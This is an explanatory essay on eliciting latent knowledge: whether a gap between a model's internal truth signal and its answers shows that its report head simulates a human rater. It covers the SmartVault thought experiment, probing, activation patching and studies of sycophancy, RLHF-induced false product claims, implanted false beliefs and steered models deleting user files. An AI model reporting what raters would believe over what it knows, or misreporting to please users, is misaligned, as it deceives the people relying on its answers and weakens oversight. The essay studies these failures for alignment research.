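# Does a gap between what a model knows and what it reports show that it simulates its human rater?

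## Two ways a report head can answer a question

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts that the people questioning it cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), posed the problem. Developers commonly teach a system to answer questions by rewarding the answers that a person judges correct. This training may produce a system that reports what it knows, or one that reports what the person would think. Nobody can tell the two apart by their answers until a case comes up in which the person is wrong.

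### The SmartVault

The standard example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which houses a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them. Its core is a *predictor*, the part of a model that infers what is happening in the world. From the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, it predicts the footage the camera would record if the system took those actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to forecast their judgments, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted footage that model scores highest.

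The scheme works as long as the footage matches the room. But many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and the search may select one that loses the diamond while the footage still looks right, because a convincing fake sits on the pedestal or the camera no longer shows what is in front of it. More cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan could defeat those too, and because an owner who must keep adding sensors to guard against his own security system is already in an unstable position.

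The ARC report proposes asking the system instead. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a thief has swapped it for a fake, its computation must include the swap somewhere, since the swap explains the picture. ARC gives informal criteria for calling this "knowing", but no formal definition. To ask the system questions, the developers add a second output stage to the model. This stage shares the computation that the predictor uses to work out what is happening, and turns the result into answers to questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The ARC report calls this component the reporter. It is also called a *report head*, because "head" is the usual word for an output stage on top of a shared network.

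The *rater* is the person or process whose judgments supply the training signal for the answers. In the SmartVault, raters are people who watch a video, see the list of actions and label what happened. They can do this reliably only in simple situations, so the developers have the building run by a weak AI whose plans people can follow and whose attempts at tampering are obvious. The developers train the report head on these easy cases and hope it will also answer honestly in the hard ones.

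Christiano and colleagues point out that dividing a model into a predictor and a report head is a simplification. In a language model, the report head is whatever part of the computation turns the model's internal state into an answer, rather than a separate component.

### Direct translator and human simulator

To show how the hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows mark what depends on what, with probabilities attached. The predictor fixes the variables it is sure of (the first part of the video and the actions), computes probabilities for all the others, and reads off the second part of the video. The rater also has a Bayes net, but with different variables. The rater sees both parts of the video and the actions, infers the rest, and answers from whichever variables the question concerns. Real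 neural networks are messier, but a training method meant to work however the predictor reasons should also work in this simple case.

A *direct translator* is a report head that reads the predictor's knowledge and puts it into human terms. Suppose the predictor has one variable for each point in space, recording what is there, while the rater has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator searches the points until it finds the diamond, then answers with the rater's value that covers that point.

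A *human simulator* is a report head that gives the answer the rater would believe, given what the rater can see. It takes only the first part of the video, the actions and the forecast of the second part from the predictor, then runs the rater's own inference on them. It does not use the predictor's variables that record where the diamond went. Christiano and colleagues contrast it with the direct translator, which also draws on the predictor but gives what the human *should* believe, rather than what the human *would* believe after seeing the video and the actions.

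In an easy case, a thief walks in through the door, takes the diamond off the pedestal in full view of the camera and leaves. The predictor's variables represent the diamond as being in the thief's bag, and its forecast of the footage shows the theft and then an empty pedestal. Someone asks whether the diamond is in the room. The direct translator reads the diamond's location from the variables, finds that it is in the thief's bag, and outputs "no". The human simulator computes what a person would conclude from watching the forecast footage, and also outputs "no". The rater watches the video and writes down "no".

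Now suppose that the thief rigs the camera to keep showing an undisturbed diamond before taking the diamond. The predictor's variables again record that the diamond is in the bag. They also record that the picture no longer depends on the room, so the predicted footage shows a diamond on its pedestal. The direct translator does the same lookup as before and outputs "no". The human simulator starts from footage of a safe diamond and a list of actions that no person could decipher. A person with that evidence would think the diamond was safe, so the simulator outputs "yes", and a rater asked to check the answer would approve it. The owner therefore still has his original problem, which is that the search procedure does well by fooling the camera.

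### Why the training loss cannot separate them

The agreement in easy cases can be put in symbols. For a given question, let Z be the internal quantity that carries the predictor's view of the fact in question, and let V be the evidence the rater can see, as the model represents it. The direct translator outputs f(Z), where f is the translation into human terms. The human simulator outputs g(V), where g is the rater's way of drawing conclusions. Training compares the report head's answer on each of n questions with the rater's label y and averages the penalties:

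L = (1/n) · Σ penalty(answer, y)

The rater produces the label by looking at the evidence, so y = g(V) for every question. When the rater and the predictor both have the facts right, f(Z) = y as well. If every training question is like this, the two report heads give the same answers and have the same loss, however many questions there are and whichever penalty the developer has chosen. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to lower its loss, could then arrive at either one, and Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which it would find. If raters make mistakes that a model can learn to copy, the human simulator has the lower loss.

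An obvious remedy is to add training cases in which an ordinary observer would be fooled but somebody knows the truth. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted operator run the vault, stage some tampering and label the resulting videos. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator knows which one he used. An observer who thinks to check for only three others will conclude that nothing happened. A report head that simulates the observer now gets some training questions wrong that the direct translator gets right.

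Better labels help less than they seem to, because a report head that simulates a more diligent person, one who checks all hundred weaknesses, could also fit them. It would go wrong only on attacks that depend on something outside human understanding, such as an effect in transistors that corrupts memory under conditions a person would think innocuous. No human operator could deliberately stage such an attack for the training set. Better labels therefore reduce the cases where the two kinds of report head disagree, but the two still disagree where the AI knows things that people don't.

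The distinction also applies beyond vaults and Bayes nets. An earlier forum post by Christiano, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, made much the same distinction between an "intended policy" of answering honestly and an "instrumental policy" of doing whatever gets a low loss, for instance by predicting what a human would say. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's verdicts. Even if all the verdicts are right, the system may have learned to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different labels to code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to spot.

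Friedl and colleagues formalize this as a theorem. They count an answer as honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world, and they call the rival an "evaluation simulator", since the evaluator need not be human. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in the situations used for training but makes some elsewhere, and the training method does not favor any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others, then the method may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The theorem shows that this can happen but does not estimate how likely it is. It would not apply to a method with a built-in bias toward honest systems, and it might not apply to one that rewards a system for what happens inside it as well as for its answers.

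### What counts as a failure

Christiano and colleagues count a false answer as a failure to elicit knowledge only if it is unambiguously wrong and the model knows better. The model has to understand the question, which it clearly does if it can predict how people would answer many hypothetical questions about diamonds and rooms. The answer also has to be wrong about something concrete, in a central case of its kind. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has clearly stolen it, but it is unclear whether one who replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years has. Finally, the model has to know that its answer is wrong, which is most plausible when it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event but denies that the event happened.

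The owner does not have to be able to follow the robbery, as long as he would understand the statement that the diamond is gone. If the thief's plan also deceives the predictor, the direct translator will wrongly answer that the diamond is safe. That error comes from the predictor's ignorance, so it does not count as a failure in this sense.

### From the vault to language models

Researchers look for this kind of failure in language models using methods from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats a probe's success as correlational evidence. It shows that the activations contain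 the information, but not whether the model uses it.

An *intervention* tests whether a model uses an internal quantity by changing that quantity and observing what happens to the output. The usual form is *activation patching*, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes as overwriting some activations during one run of the model with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three runs. In the first two, the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with a single activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts toward "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the change. If the output stays the same, the relevant information was elsewhere.

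Human raters judge the responses of present-day language models as part of *training on human feedback*, or RLHF. In the classic form that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against that reward. Usually the raters compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns scores that predict which response a rater will prefer.

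*Sycophancy* means shifting an answer toward what the user has said or seems to want. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how raters who favor agreeable responses can produce a reward that favors those responses too, which optimization then amplifies. Sycophancy also has sources other than human feedback. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models and found that most of the sycophancy was already present before preference training began. Sycophancy also differs from simulating a rater, because a sycophantic answer follows the user's opinion, while a human simulator gives the conclusion that the rater would draw from the evidence. When a user gets a sum wrong, for example, the rater may well be able to work it out correctly.

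*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) restates the two kinds of reporter for language models and says recent evidence suggests that the gap between internal knowledge and output is "empirical rather than purely theoretical". The evidence it cites includes studies in which a model's internal states predict whether a claim is true even when the text it has generated is misleading. A human simulator could produce this pattern, but a direct translator also reads its answers from knowledge elsewhere in the model. Does a gap between what a model knows and what it reports show that it simulates its human rater, and if not, what further fact about the report head would?

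## When an internal signal counts as knowledge kept apart from the answer

*Knowledge-report separation* means that a model contains an internal signal that tracks the truth and is distinct from whatever determines its answer. The argument that such a model simulates its rater starts from this separation. Usually a researcher trains a probe on the model's activations and finds that it sorts true statements from false ones more accurately than the model's answers do. This correlation doesn't establish whether the model uses the information, or whether the report head does.

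### Decodable, used, and used by the report head

The truth about a question is *decodable* if some classifier can recover it from a signal in the model's activations. The model *uses* that signal if changing it would change something the model does. The report head uses it if changing it would change the answer to the question. The truth can be decodable without the model using the signal, and the model can use the signal without the report head using it.

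A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor keeps a nearly complete copy of the early footage in its activations. A probe could learn to read the color of the thief's gloves from that copy, even if the color made no difference to the predictor's forecast. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) note in *Cognitive Dissonance* that a failed probe doesn't prove the information is absent either, since the model may hold it in a form that this kind of probe cannot read.

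A model can also use a signal that its report head does not use. If the report head is a human simulator, the predictor uses the diamond's position to forecast the footage, but changing that position would change the answer only if it first changed the footage.

### ARC's criteria for knowledge

Christiano and colleagues use informal criteria to judge whether a model "knows" something. They require, among other things, that the model understands a concrete question and gives a clearly wrong answer, which is also what they require for an unambiguous failure. The thing in question must also have visible effects that people roughly understand.

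The other criteria concern the computation. The fact must matter to the task, so that the best output would have been different if the fact had been different. Some feature of the computation must be robustly correlated with the fact, and this correlation must cause the model's lower loss. The feature must also lower the loss on the particular input, not only on average.

The diamond's position meets these conditions when the predictor forecasts the footage well because its variables follow the diamond. The color of the gloves doesn't meet them, because a correlation that contributes nothing to the forecast doesn't lower the loss. The condition about the particular input excludes cases where a predictor follows the diamond through ordinary footage but forecasts a rigged camera's output by a shortcut that ignores the diamond. In the rigged case, it would be doubtful whether the model knew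 that the diamond was gone.

The loss in these criteria is the loss on the model's main task, which in the SmartVault is predicting footage. A model can therefore know where the diamond is, in ARC's sense, whether or not its report head uses that knowledge. Christiano and colleagues leave the final verdict to human judgment. They do not offer the criteria as necessary conditions or know how to test them in an arbitrary case. A probe on its own tests only the correlation. Interventions come closer to testing the causal part, though they usually measure a change in the model's output rather than in its loss.

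### What a probe may be reading

A probe learns whatever best separates the examples its designer labeled "true" from those labeled "false". That could be whether the model treats each statement as true, but other properties may separate the examples just as well.

A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones may instead detect whether a statement fits the text around it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in the language model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, such as that cakes are usually baked at 450°F rather than 350°F. In one version of the experiment, they used only a persuasive system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. They had trained a probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions and checked that it worked on other simple statements. With this prompt, the probe classified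 most of the false claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Yet the prompted model often gave up its claim when a second model argued against it, and Slocum and colleagues conclude that its underlying belief had not changed. On that interpretation, the probe was detecting what the current text supported.

A probe may also pick up likelihood, or how typical a statement is, because true statements tend to resemble ordinary writing more than false ones do. Slocum and colleagues found signs of this in a different probe, which they had trained to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. They analyzed it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into simpler features. Some of the features that pushed the probe toward "true" responded to statistically typical or culturally conventional text. The documents used to implant the claims contained more words for surprise than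 ordinary web pages do, and the researchers suspect that the probe relied on this difference.

If a probe's training labels are all correct, they fit both a feature that carries the model's own view and one that carries the view of a well-informed person, which a language model could have learned from what people write. The training loss leaves the same ambiguity in the report head, where f(Z) and g(V) agree whenever the rater is right. A probe trained on questions that people find easy could have learned either feature, so a researcher must test it on questions that people get wrong to find out which.

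### Why probes and answers disagree

Some early researchers compared the gap between probes and answers to lying. Liu and colleagues looked for other explanations in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which were trained only to predict text, so reinforcement learning could not have taught them to misreport what they knew. They compared the answer each model rated more probable with the output of a linear probe trained on labeled question-answer pairs. The probe was more accurate on all three datasets, but by very different margins. For GPT-J, the probe's accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 61.8% for the model's answers, on questions from web searches, 88.6% compared with 84.1% on science exam questions, and 71.0% compared with 50.4% on a set of true and false assertions.

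Liu and colleagues then sorted the disagreements by confidence:

- In *confabulation*, the model confidently gives a wrong answer while the probe is unsure.
- In *heterogeneity*, the probe does better on some groups of questions and the model's answers do better on others.
- In *deception*, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues kept this word from earlier work and did not mean that the models had any intent.

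"Deception" was common only among the true and false assertions, where the probe also made many errors. On the other datasets, most disagreements arose because the model or the probe was uncertain. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning that when it gave a probability of 70%, it was right about 70% of the time. The model's answers also contained information that the probe lacked. In four of six cases, a weighted average of the two predictions was more accurate than the probe alone, and for GPT-J its accuracy was 90.5% on the science questions.

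The comparison favored the probe because it had learned from many labeled examples, while the model had to answer without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and by 4.0 on the assertions, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on the search questions. Some of the original gap therefore came from the model's lack of practice at the task. Liu and colleagues tested small models with one prompt template per experiment, so the proportions may be quite different in current systems. But researchers have to rule out each of these explanations before counting a gap as knowledge that the model holds back.

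An apparent gap between knowledge and report is sometimes a difference between a model's answers on two occasions. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, using requests such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". They kept a wrong answer, such as Hillary Clinton, only if the model's replies to separate questions ("Where was Hillary Clinton born?") showed that it had the facts needed to reject that answer. They then checked whether the model would take the answer back if it continued writing. The best model did so in 26% of cases on one dataset, and the worst result was 1.5%.

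To see what the models treated as true at that moment, Yang and Jia trained probes on 2,400 correct and incorrect answers from three unrelated question sets, then applied them to the activations at the end of the model's own answer. The probes predicted poorly whether the answer was correct, but much better whether the model would retract it. When a model did not retract a wrong answer, the probes tended to classify that answer as correct, so in these cases the model was not overriding an accurate signal. It had the relevant facts stored and could produce them when asked directly, but it had not used them in its answer.

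Yang and Jia also showed that the models use this signal. They computed the average difference in activations between correct and incorrect answers on the unrelated question sets, then added or subtracted it at the last token (word or piece of a word) of the model's answer. Pushing the activations toward "incorrect" raised the retraction rate above 70%, while pushing them toward "correct" brought it close to zero. Since a retraction is a statement about whether an answer is right, the signal influences what the model reports. It did so even when it was wrong, as about half of Llama's retractions after a push toward "incorrect" were of correct answers.

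Part of the effect came from giving the model more room to reconsider. On one dataset, Llama normally ended its reply right after the answer in 74% of cases, but in only 0.2% after a push toward "incorrect". Instead it added details such as a birthplace, which could expose the mistake. The push still worked when Yang and Jia forced the model to continue by adding the word "is" after the name. They then copied only the attention values, the content that later tokens draw from the answer, from the altered run into an unaltered one. This reproduced the full effect on that dataset and much of it on the other.

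### The signal before and after training on answers

If training on answers had created the truth signal, a model without that training should lack the signal or have a quite different one. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with their post-trained versions. One post-trained version had learned from example responses, and another, the "Instruct" version, had gone through every stage of its developer's post-training. Du and colleagues showed the models four worked examples, then gave them simple statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and asked for TRUE or FALSE. They defined each model's truth direction as its average activation for true statements minus its average activation for false ones.

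The directions were nearly the same in all the versions, and probes built from the base model's activations also worked on the others. On statements about cities, the Llama 3.1 8B Instruct model's own probe was right 94.7% of the time, and the base model's probe, applied to the Instruct model, was right 95.9% of the time. Over six datasets and both post-trained Llama versions, using the base model's probe instead raised or lowered accuracy by at most 3.8 points. Adding the base model's direction to the Instruct model's activations shifted answers between TRUE and FALSE about as strongly as adding the Instruct model's own direction.

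Du and colleagues' method could detect a change, since it found one in the direction that governs refusals. The Llama Instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction left it at 95%. Training on answers thus changed how the model refuses but left the truth direction mostly the same.

Some of the knowledge did change form. When Du and colleagues copied activations carrying a fact from a base model into its post-trained version, the fact almost always transferred, but copying in the opposite direction often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations and develops some new ones. They measured the truth direction at the last token of a prompt that called for TRUE or FALSE. A model that usually answers correctly is already preparing the right word at that point, so the direction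 may partly represent the coming answer rather than a separate judgment about the fact. Still, the directions in the base and post-trained models are nearly identical, so most of the signal was there before the models had any training on answers. That makes it hard to regard the signal as a by-product of raters' judgments.

Training can nevertheless change how the signal classifies a particular claim. Besides using prompts, Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims by fine-tuning the model. For each claim, they used 40,000 synthetic documents, including articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true, and mixed them with as many ordinary web pages. The fine-tuned model used most of the claims in practical tasks and defended them in debate. The truth probe also classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. The exceptions were mostly claims that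 contradicted basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

These results are compatible with Du and colleagues' findings, because a truth direction can survive training while individual claims move from one end of it to the other. Yang and Jia saw claims move toward the correct end when they fine-tuned Llama to retract its wrong answers. The model then retracted 85% of them on one dataset, up from 26%, and the original belief probes tracked correctness more closely. The absence of a gap doesn't prove that a model is accurate, because training on false documents can make both its internal signal and its answers wrong.

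Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a model keeps a trace of the truth after false claims are implanted in it. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model, added 20 topics they had left unaltered, and trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics to classify statements about the remaining one. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. A successful probe may be detecting a leftover belief in the original fact or responding to the unusual wording of the synthetic documents.

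### A state that models act on but do not report

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) tested all three levels (decodable, used, and used by the report head) on the same internal state. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had earlier identified a "pain direction" in several open models, a pattern of activation that separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Ferrara added this direction to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 2.5 32B while the models read and answered neutral tasks. In the next turn, Ferrara asked each model whether anything had changed, with five options: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing. Some runs used Qwen models with an adapter (a small set of added weights) that removed their trained habit of denying feelings.

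A model might infer its state from its own odd output, so Ferrara included text-only runs, in which the model was given its altered answer but no longer had the pain direction in its activations. Other controls added nothing, or added random directions that disturbed the output about as much as the pain direction did.

The models almost never named the pain. In 35 of the 36 combinations of model, wording and dose, the 7B and 8B models never answered "pain". In the remaining combination, Llama gave that answer in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 from the text alone. Qwen 32B never gave it in 2,880 trials. Leaving the direction on during the question made little difference at about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues used, where no model named pain in more than 1.9% of its reports. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports, but it also detected pain in 38.3% of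 trials when Ferrara asked it about the tone of a neutral passage by someone else, so the added direction was probably affecting whatever the model wrote.

At the last token before the report, a probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% in the text-only runs. The models also acted on the state. When Qwen 32B had to choose between deleting the user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% of trials under the pain direction, 29% under sadness, and none when Ferrara added no direction. In a related task, Ferrara asked for a report after each choice. The model chose to delete the user's files or photographs in 373 trials, and never named pain in the report that followed. The order of the options in the prompt strongly affected these choices, so the percentages don't cleanly measure the state's influence.

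Ferrara then trained a new adapter on 80 tasks to name the added direction. The visible text was identical in every condition, so the answer could come only from the activations. On 40 further tasks, the trained 7B and 8B models named the condition correctly every time. Without the training, the same models never named pain, sadness or fear. The untrained models therefore had the information needed for a correct report at the point where the report forms, but did not use it to answer.

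The experiment has limits as a model of latent knowledge. Ferrara inserted the state from outside, so the models had not inferred it from evidence, and nothing suggests that it lowered their loss on any task, as ARC's criteria would require. The adapter may also have created a route from the activations to the report instead of opening one that already existed. To see how general the route was, Ferrara trained adapters on six directions and tested them on five new ones. With the wording used in training, Llama named none of the new directions correctly, and Qwen named them correctly in at most 6% of trials, calling sadness "pain" every time. These results give no sign that the untrained models had an unused general ability to report their internal states.

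## The argument from separation and the direct-translator reply

Suppose a researcher has ruled out the other explanations for a probe's success and is confident that a model carries an accurate signal about some claim, p. The model still answers that p is false. A human simulator would behave in this way, so it is tempting to conclude that training has produced one. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

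1. The model carries an accurate internal signal about p.
2. That signal is distinct from whatever determines the model's answer.
3. The model's answer denies p.
4. A human simulator has exactly this structure when the rater would be wrong about p: its predictor has the facts right, and its report head outputs the rater's belief.
5. Therefore, training has produced a human simulator.

If p is the claim that the diamond is gone, the premises and the conclusion are all true of a SmartVault with a rigged camera and a human simulator. But the argument is useful only if the premises would be false of a model with a different kind of report head.

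### Who comes close to making the argument

This version is a reconstruction. Several authors accept most of its premises, but those who come closest do not draw its conclusion.

Harris and colleagues come close to the argument from separation when they use the direct translator and the human simulator to illustrate the gap between knowledge and output. Besides the studies of internal states and misleading text, they cite evidence that models can estimate whether their own answers are correct and that researchers can find truth-related directions in a model's activations without labels. This evidence supports the premise that models carry accurate signals, but as Harris and colleagues describe it, none of it concerns what an evaluator can see, so it does not connect false answers to a rater's limited view. They conclude only that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express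 it.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) identifies training as one cause of the gap. It studied a shopping assistant that had information about product features, while the customer could see only the price. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on human feedback for immediate customer satisfaction made it far more likely to claim that a product had the feature the customer wanted. When the product lacked the feature, such claims rose from 11.8% of cases to 67.9%. When the assistant had no information about the feature, they rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that it had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

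Their explanation is indifference to truth, which is different from simulating a rater. A customer who sees only the price has no grounds for believing that a product has a particular feature, so a report head that worked out what this customer should conclude would answer "unknown". The fine-tuned model gave that answer in less than 10% of cases in every condition. The beliefs in this experiment also came from another of the model's outputs, which is weaker evidence of an internal signal than a probe.

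Other researchers describe the same pattern as lying. The AI company Anthropic collected about 200,000 labeled examples of honest and dishonest behavior from eight model families. In one set of tests, its researchers asked a model a factual question in a neutral setting, then applied pressure and checked whether the model contradicted its earlier answer. This test compares the two answers and does not measure whether the model intended to deceive anyone.

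Christiano did not make this inference. In a forum post, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, he proposed an experiment on a model like GPT-3 that had learned to predict both French and English text. Trainers would teach it to answer questions in English about the grammar and vocabulary of French sentences, then test it on questions about tone, such as whether the speaker seems angry or sad. The model must have some knowledge of tone, because it uses connotations to predict the next word. If it answered the tone questions wrongly, it would satisfy the first three premises. But Christiano did not expect existing systems to have learned to tell people what they want to hear, and he wrote that generalization "could fail for any number of other reasons". He regarded such failures as more "mundane" problems that researchers could study.

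### Why the premises do not prove the conclusion

As a deduction, the argument affirms the consequent, which means it infers "A" from "if A, then B" and "B". Under the fourth premise, a human simulator will have an accurate signal and give a false answer whenever the rater would be wrong. The premise does not rule out other kinds of model behaving this way.

GPT-J is a counterexample. Liu and colleagues found questions that a probe of GPT-J got right and the model itself answered wrongly. But GPT-J had learned only to predict text, so it had no rater to simulate, although it may have imitated the people who wrote its training text.

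A faulty direct translator would be another counterexample. Imagine the SmartVault's translator searches the predictor's variables for the diamond but wrongly treats one corner of the room as outside the building. Someone moves the diamond to that corner in full view of the camera. The predictor has the diamond's position right, but the translator answers that it is no longer in the room. A rater watching the footage would see the diamond in the corner, so a human simulator would have answered correctly. The model has an accurate signal but gives a false answer because its report head is not a human simulator.

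The argument would be valid if the fourth premise were that *only* human simulators have this structure, but these two examples show that that version would be false.

### The argument as an inference to the best explanation

A defender of the argument can present it as an *inference to the best explanation* rather than as a proof. Such an inference accepts the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence if it were true. Its conclusion is only probable, but it can stand even if other explanations are possible, provided they are worse.

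In this version, the defender begins with the fact that raters rewarded the answers they judged correct, so their beliefs shaped the report head. The model now denies p despite carrying an accurate signal that p is true, and a person with the rater's evidence would deny p too. Ignorance does not explain the denial, because the model has the information. Random error could explain one false answer, but it would be a poor explanation if the model repeatedly made the same mistakes as the rater. The human simulator hypothesis explains both why the answers are false and why they match the rater's mistakes.

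This is stronger than the deductive version because it adds a fact about the rater, namely that the model's errors match those a person would make. A match is stronger evidence when a question has more possible wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one, so any false answer will match a mistaken rater's. If a question has twenty possible answers and the model keeps choosing the same wrong one a rater would, coincidence is much less likely.

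The inference also depends on how good the rival explanations are. For example, researchers often explain sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief, as an attempt to win approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose instead that models give too much weight to claims in the prompt. They found that a user's false belief shifted answers by a similar amount whether the user or only a private grader would see the answers. The model in *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* was already sycophantic when its training on human feedback began.

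In both versions of the argument, a gap between what a model knows and what it reports is a sign that the model is a human simulator. The direct-translator reply is an objection to this inference.

### A direct translator also keeps its knowledge separate

In ARC's set-up, adding a report head must not make the model much worse at its original task of predicting the footage. The model therefore needs accurate information about the diamond, no matter how it answers questions.

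Two SmartVaults could have identical predictors but answer questions differently, one through a direct translator and the other through a human simulator. If a thief rigs the camera and takes the diamond, both predictors store "in the thief's bag" in the same variables, but the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. A researcher who probed only the predictors would get identical results and could not tell which vault had the human simulator.

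In both vaults, therefore, one component has an accurate signal and another produces the answer. Neither report head stores the knowledge itself. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposals from a contest on the problem, the two heads differ in which parts of the predictor they need to access.

A researcher could find a long chain of computation between a model's knowledge and its answer even if the model were honest. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents the world through low-level physics and a person who asks how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents the world as molecules, the translator has to work out which groups of molecules are people. If it represents the world as atoms or fields, the translation is even more complicated.

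The defender might object that a translator's knowledge is not "distinct" from what determines its answer, since the answer depends on that knowledge. "Distinct" could mean two things in the second premise. It could mean that the two are different things, as a car's fuel gauge is distinct from the fuel in the tank even though the reading depends on the fuel. A direct translator's answer is distinct from the predictor's knowledge in this sense. The premise could instead mean that the knowledge makes no difference to the answer, as when a gauge is disconnected from the tank. A working translator would not satisfy that stronger premise.

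If "distinct" has the weaker meaning, the premise is true of both kinds of report head. Establishing the stronger premise would take an intervention. A probe cannot establish it, so separation as researchers usually measure it does not support that version of the premise.

Real language models do not have such a clear boundary between predictor and report head. Training a model to answer questions can also change the computation they share, so learning to translate and learning to simulate might leave somewhat different internal signals. The difference may be small, since Du and colleagues found nearly the same truth direction before and after post-training. The two-vault example avoids this complication by keeping the predictor fixed.

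### The evidence from separation as a likelihood ratio

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly evidence favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Let S be the hypothesis that the report head is a human simulator, T the hypothesis that it is a direct translator, and E the finding that the model has an accurate signal separate from the component that answers. Bayes' rule then gives:

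P(S | E) / P(T | E) = [P(E | S) / P(E | T)] × [P(S) / P(T)]

The last fraction is the prior odds, meaning the odds before considering the evidence. Both kinds of report head come with a separate predictor, so E is equally probable under both hypotheses and the likelihood ratio is 1. If the prior odds are even, the probability of a human simulator remains 50%.

The same holds if the probe is unreliable. A probe that detects the signal 90% of the time in either kind of model gives a ratio of 0.9/0.9, which is also 1. A better probe would make the researcher more confident that the signal exists, but it would not favor either report head.

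Equal prior odds are a convenient assumption. Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes both honest answering and predicting human answers as natural things for an AI to learn, but doesn't estimate how likely each is. Someone who thinks a human simulator is four times as likely as a direct translator will still think so after learning about the separation.

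Separation can still make a human simulator seem more likely when the comparison includes a model that doesn't know the answer. Suppose a researcher gives a one-third probability to each of three possibilities: a human simulator, a direct translator and a model without the relevant knowledge. A probe then finds an accurate signal, which was certain for the first two and had a 10% chance of occurring by accident for the third. The probability of a human simulator rises from 33% to about 48%, but so does the probability of a direct translator, because the signal is evidence that the model knows the answer and not evidence about how it reports what it knows.

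In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues provide an experimental parallel. They fine-tuned models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. In one task, the models learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts if its first digit was one too high.

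They then used the correct labels to train probes on the activations from each kind of prompt. On hard questions, the probes scored 0.867 for Alice's prompts and 0.862 for Bob's, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The truth was almost equally easy to read from the activations whether or not the model was answering truthfully. A researcher who saw only one of these scores could hardly have guessed from it which kind of answer the model was giving, although the scores are not likelihoods.

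The signal was also largely independent of the answer. Probes trained only on Alice's prompts, where the model's answers were correct, usually still tracked the truth on Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts. The models therefore also had an accurate signal when they answered truthfully, but a researcher looking for disagreements between probe and answer would have noticed it only on Bob's prompts.

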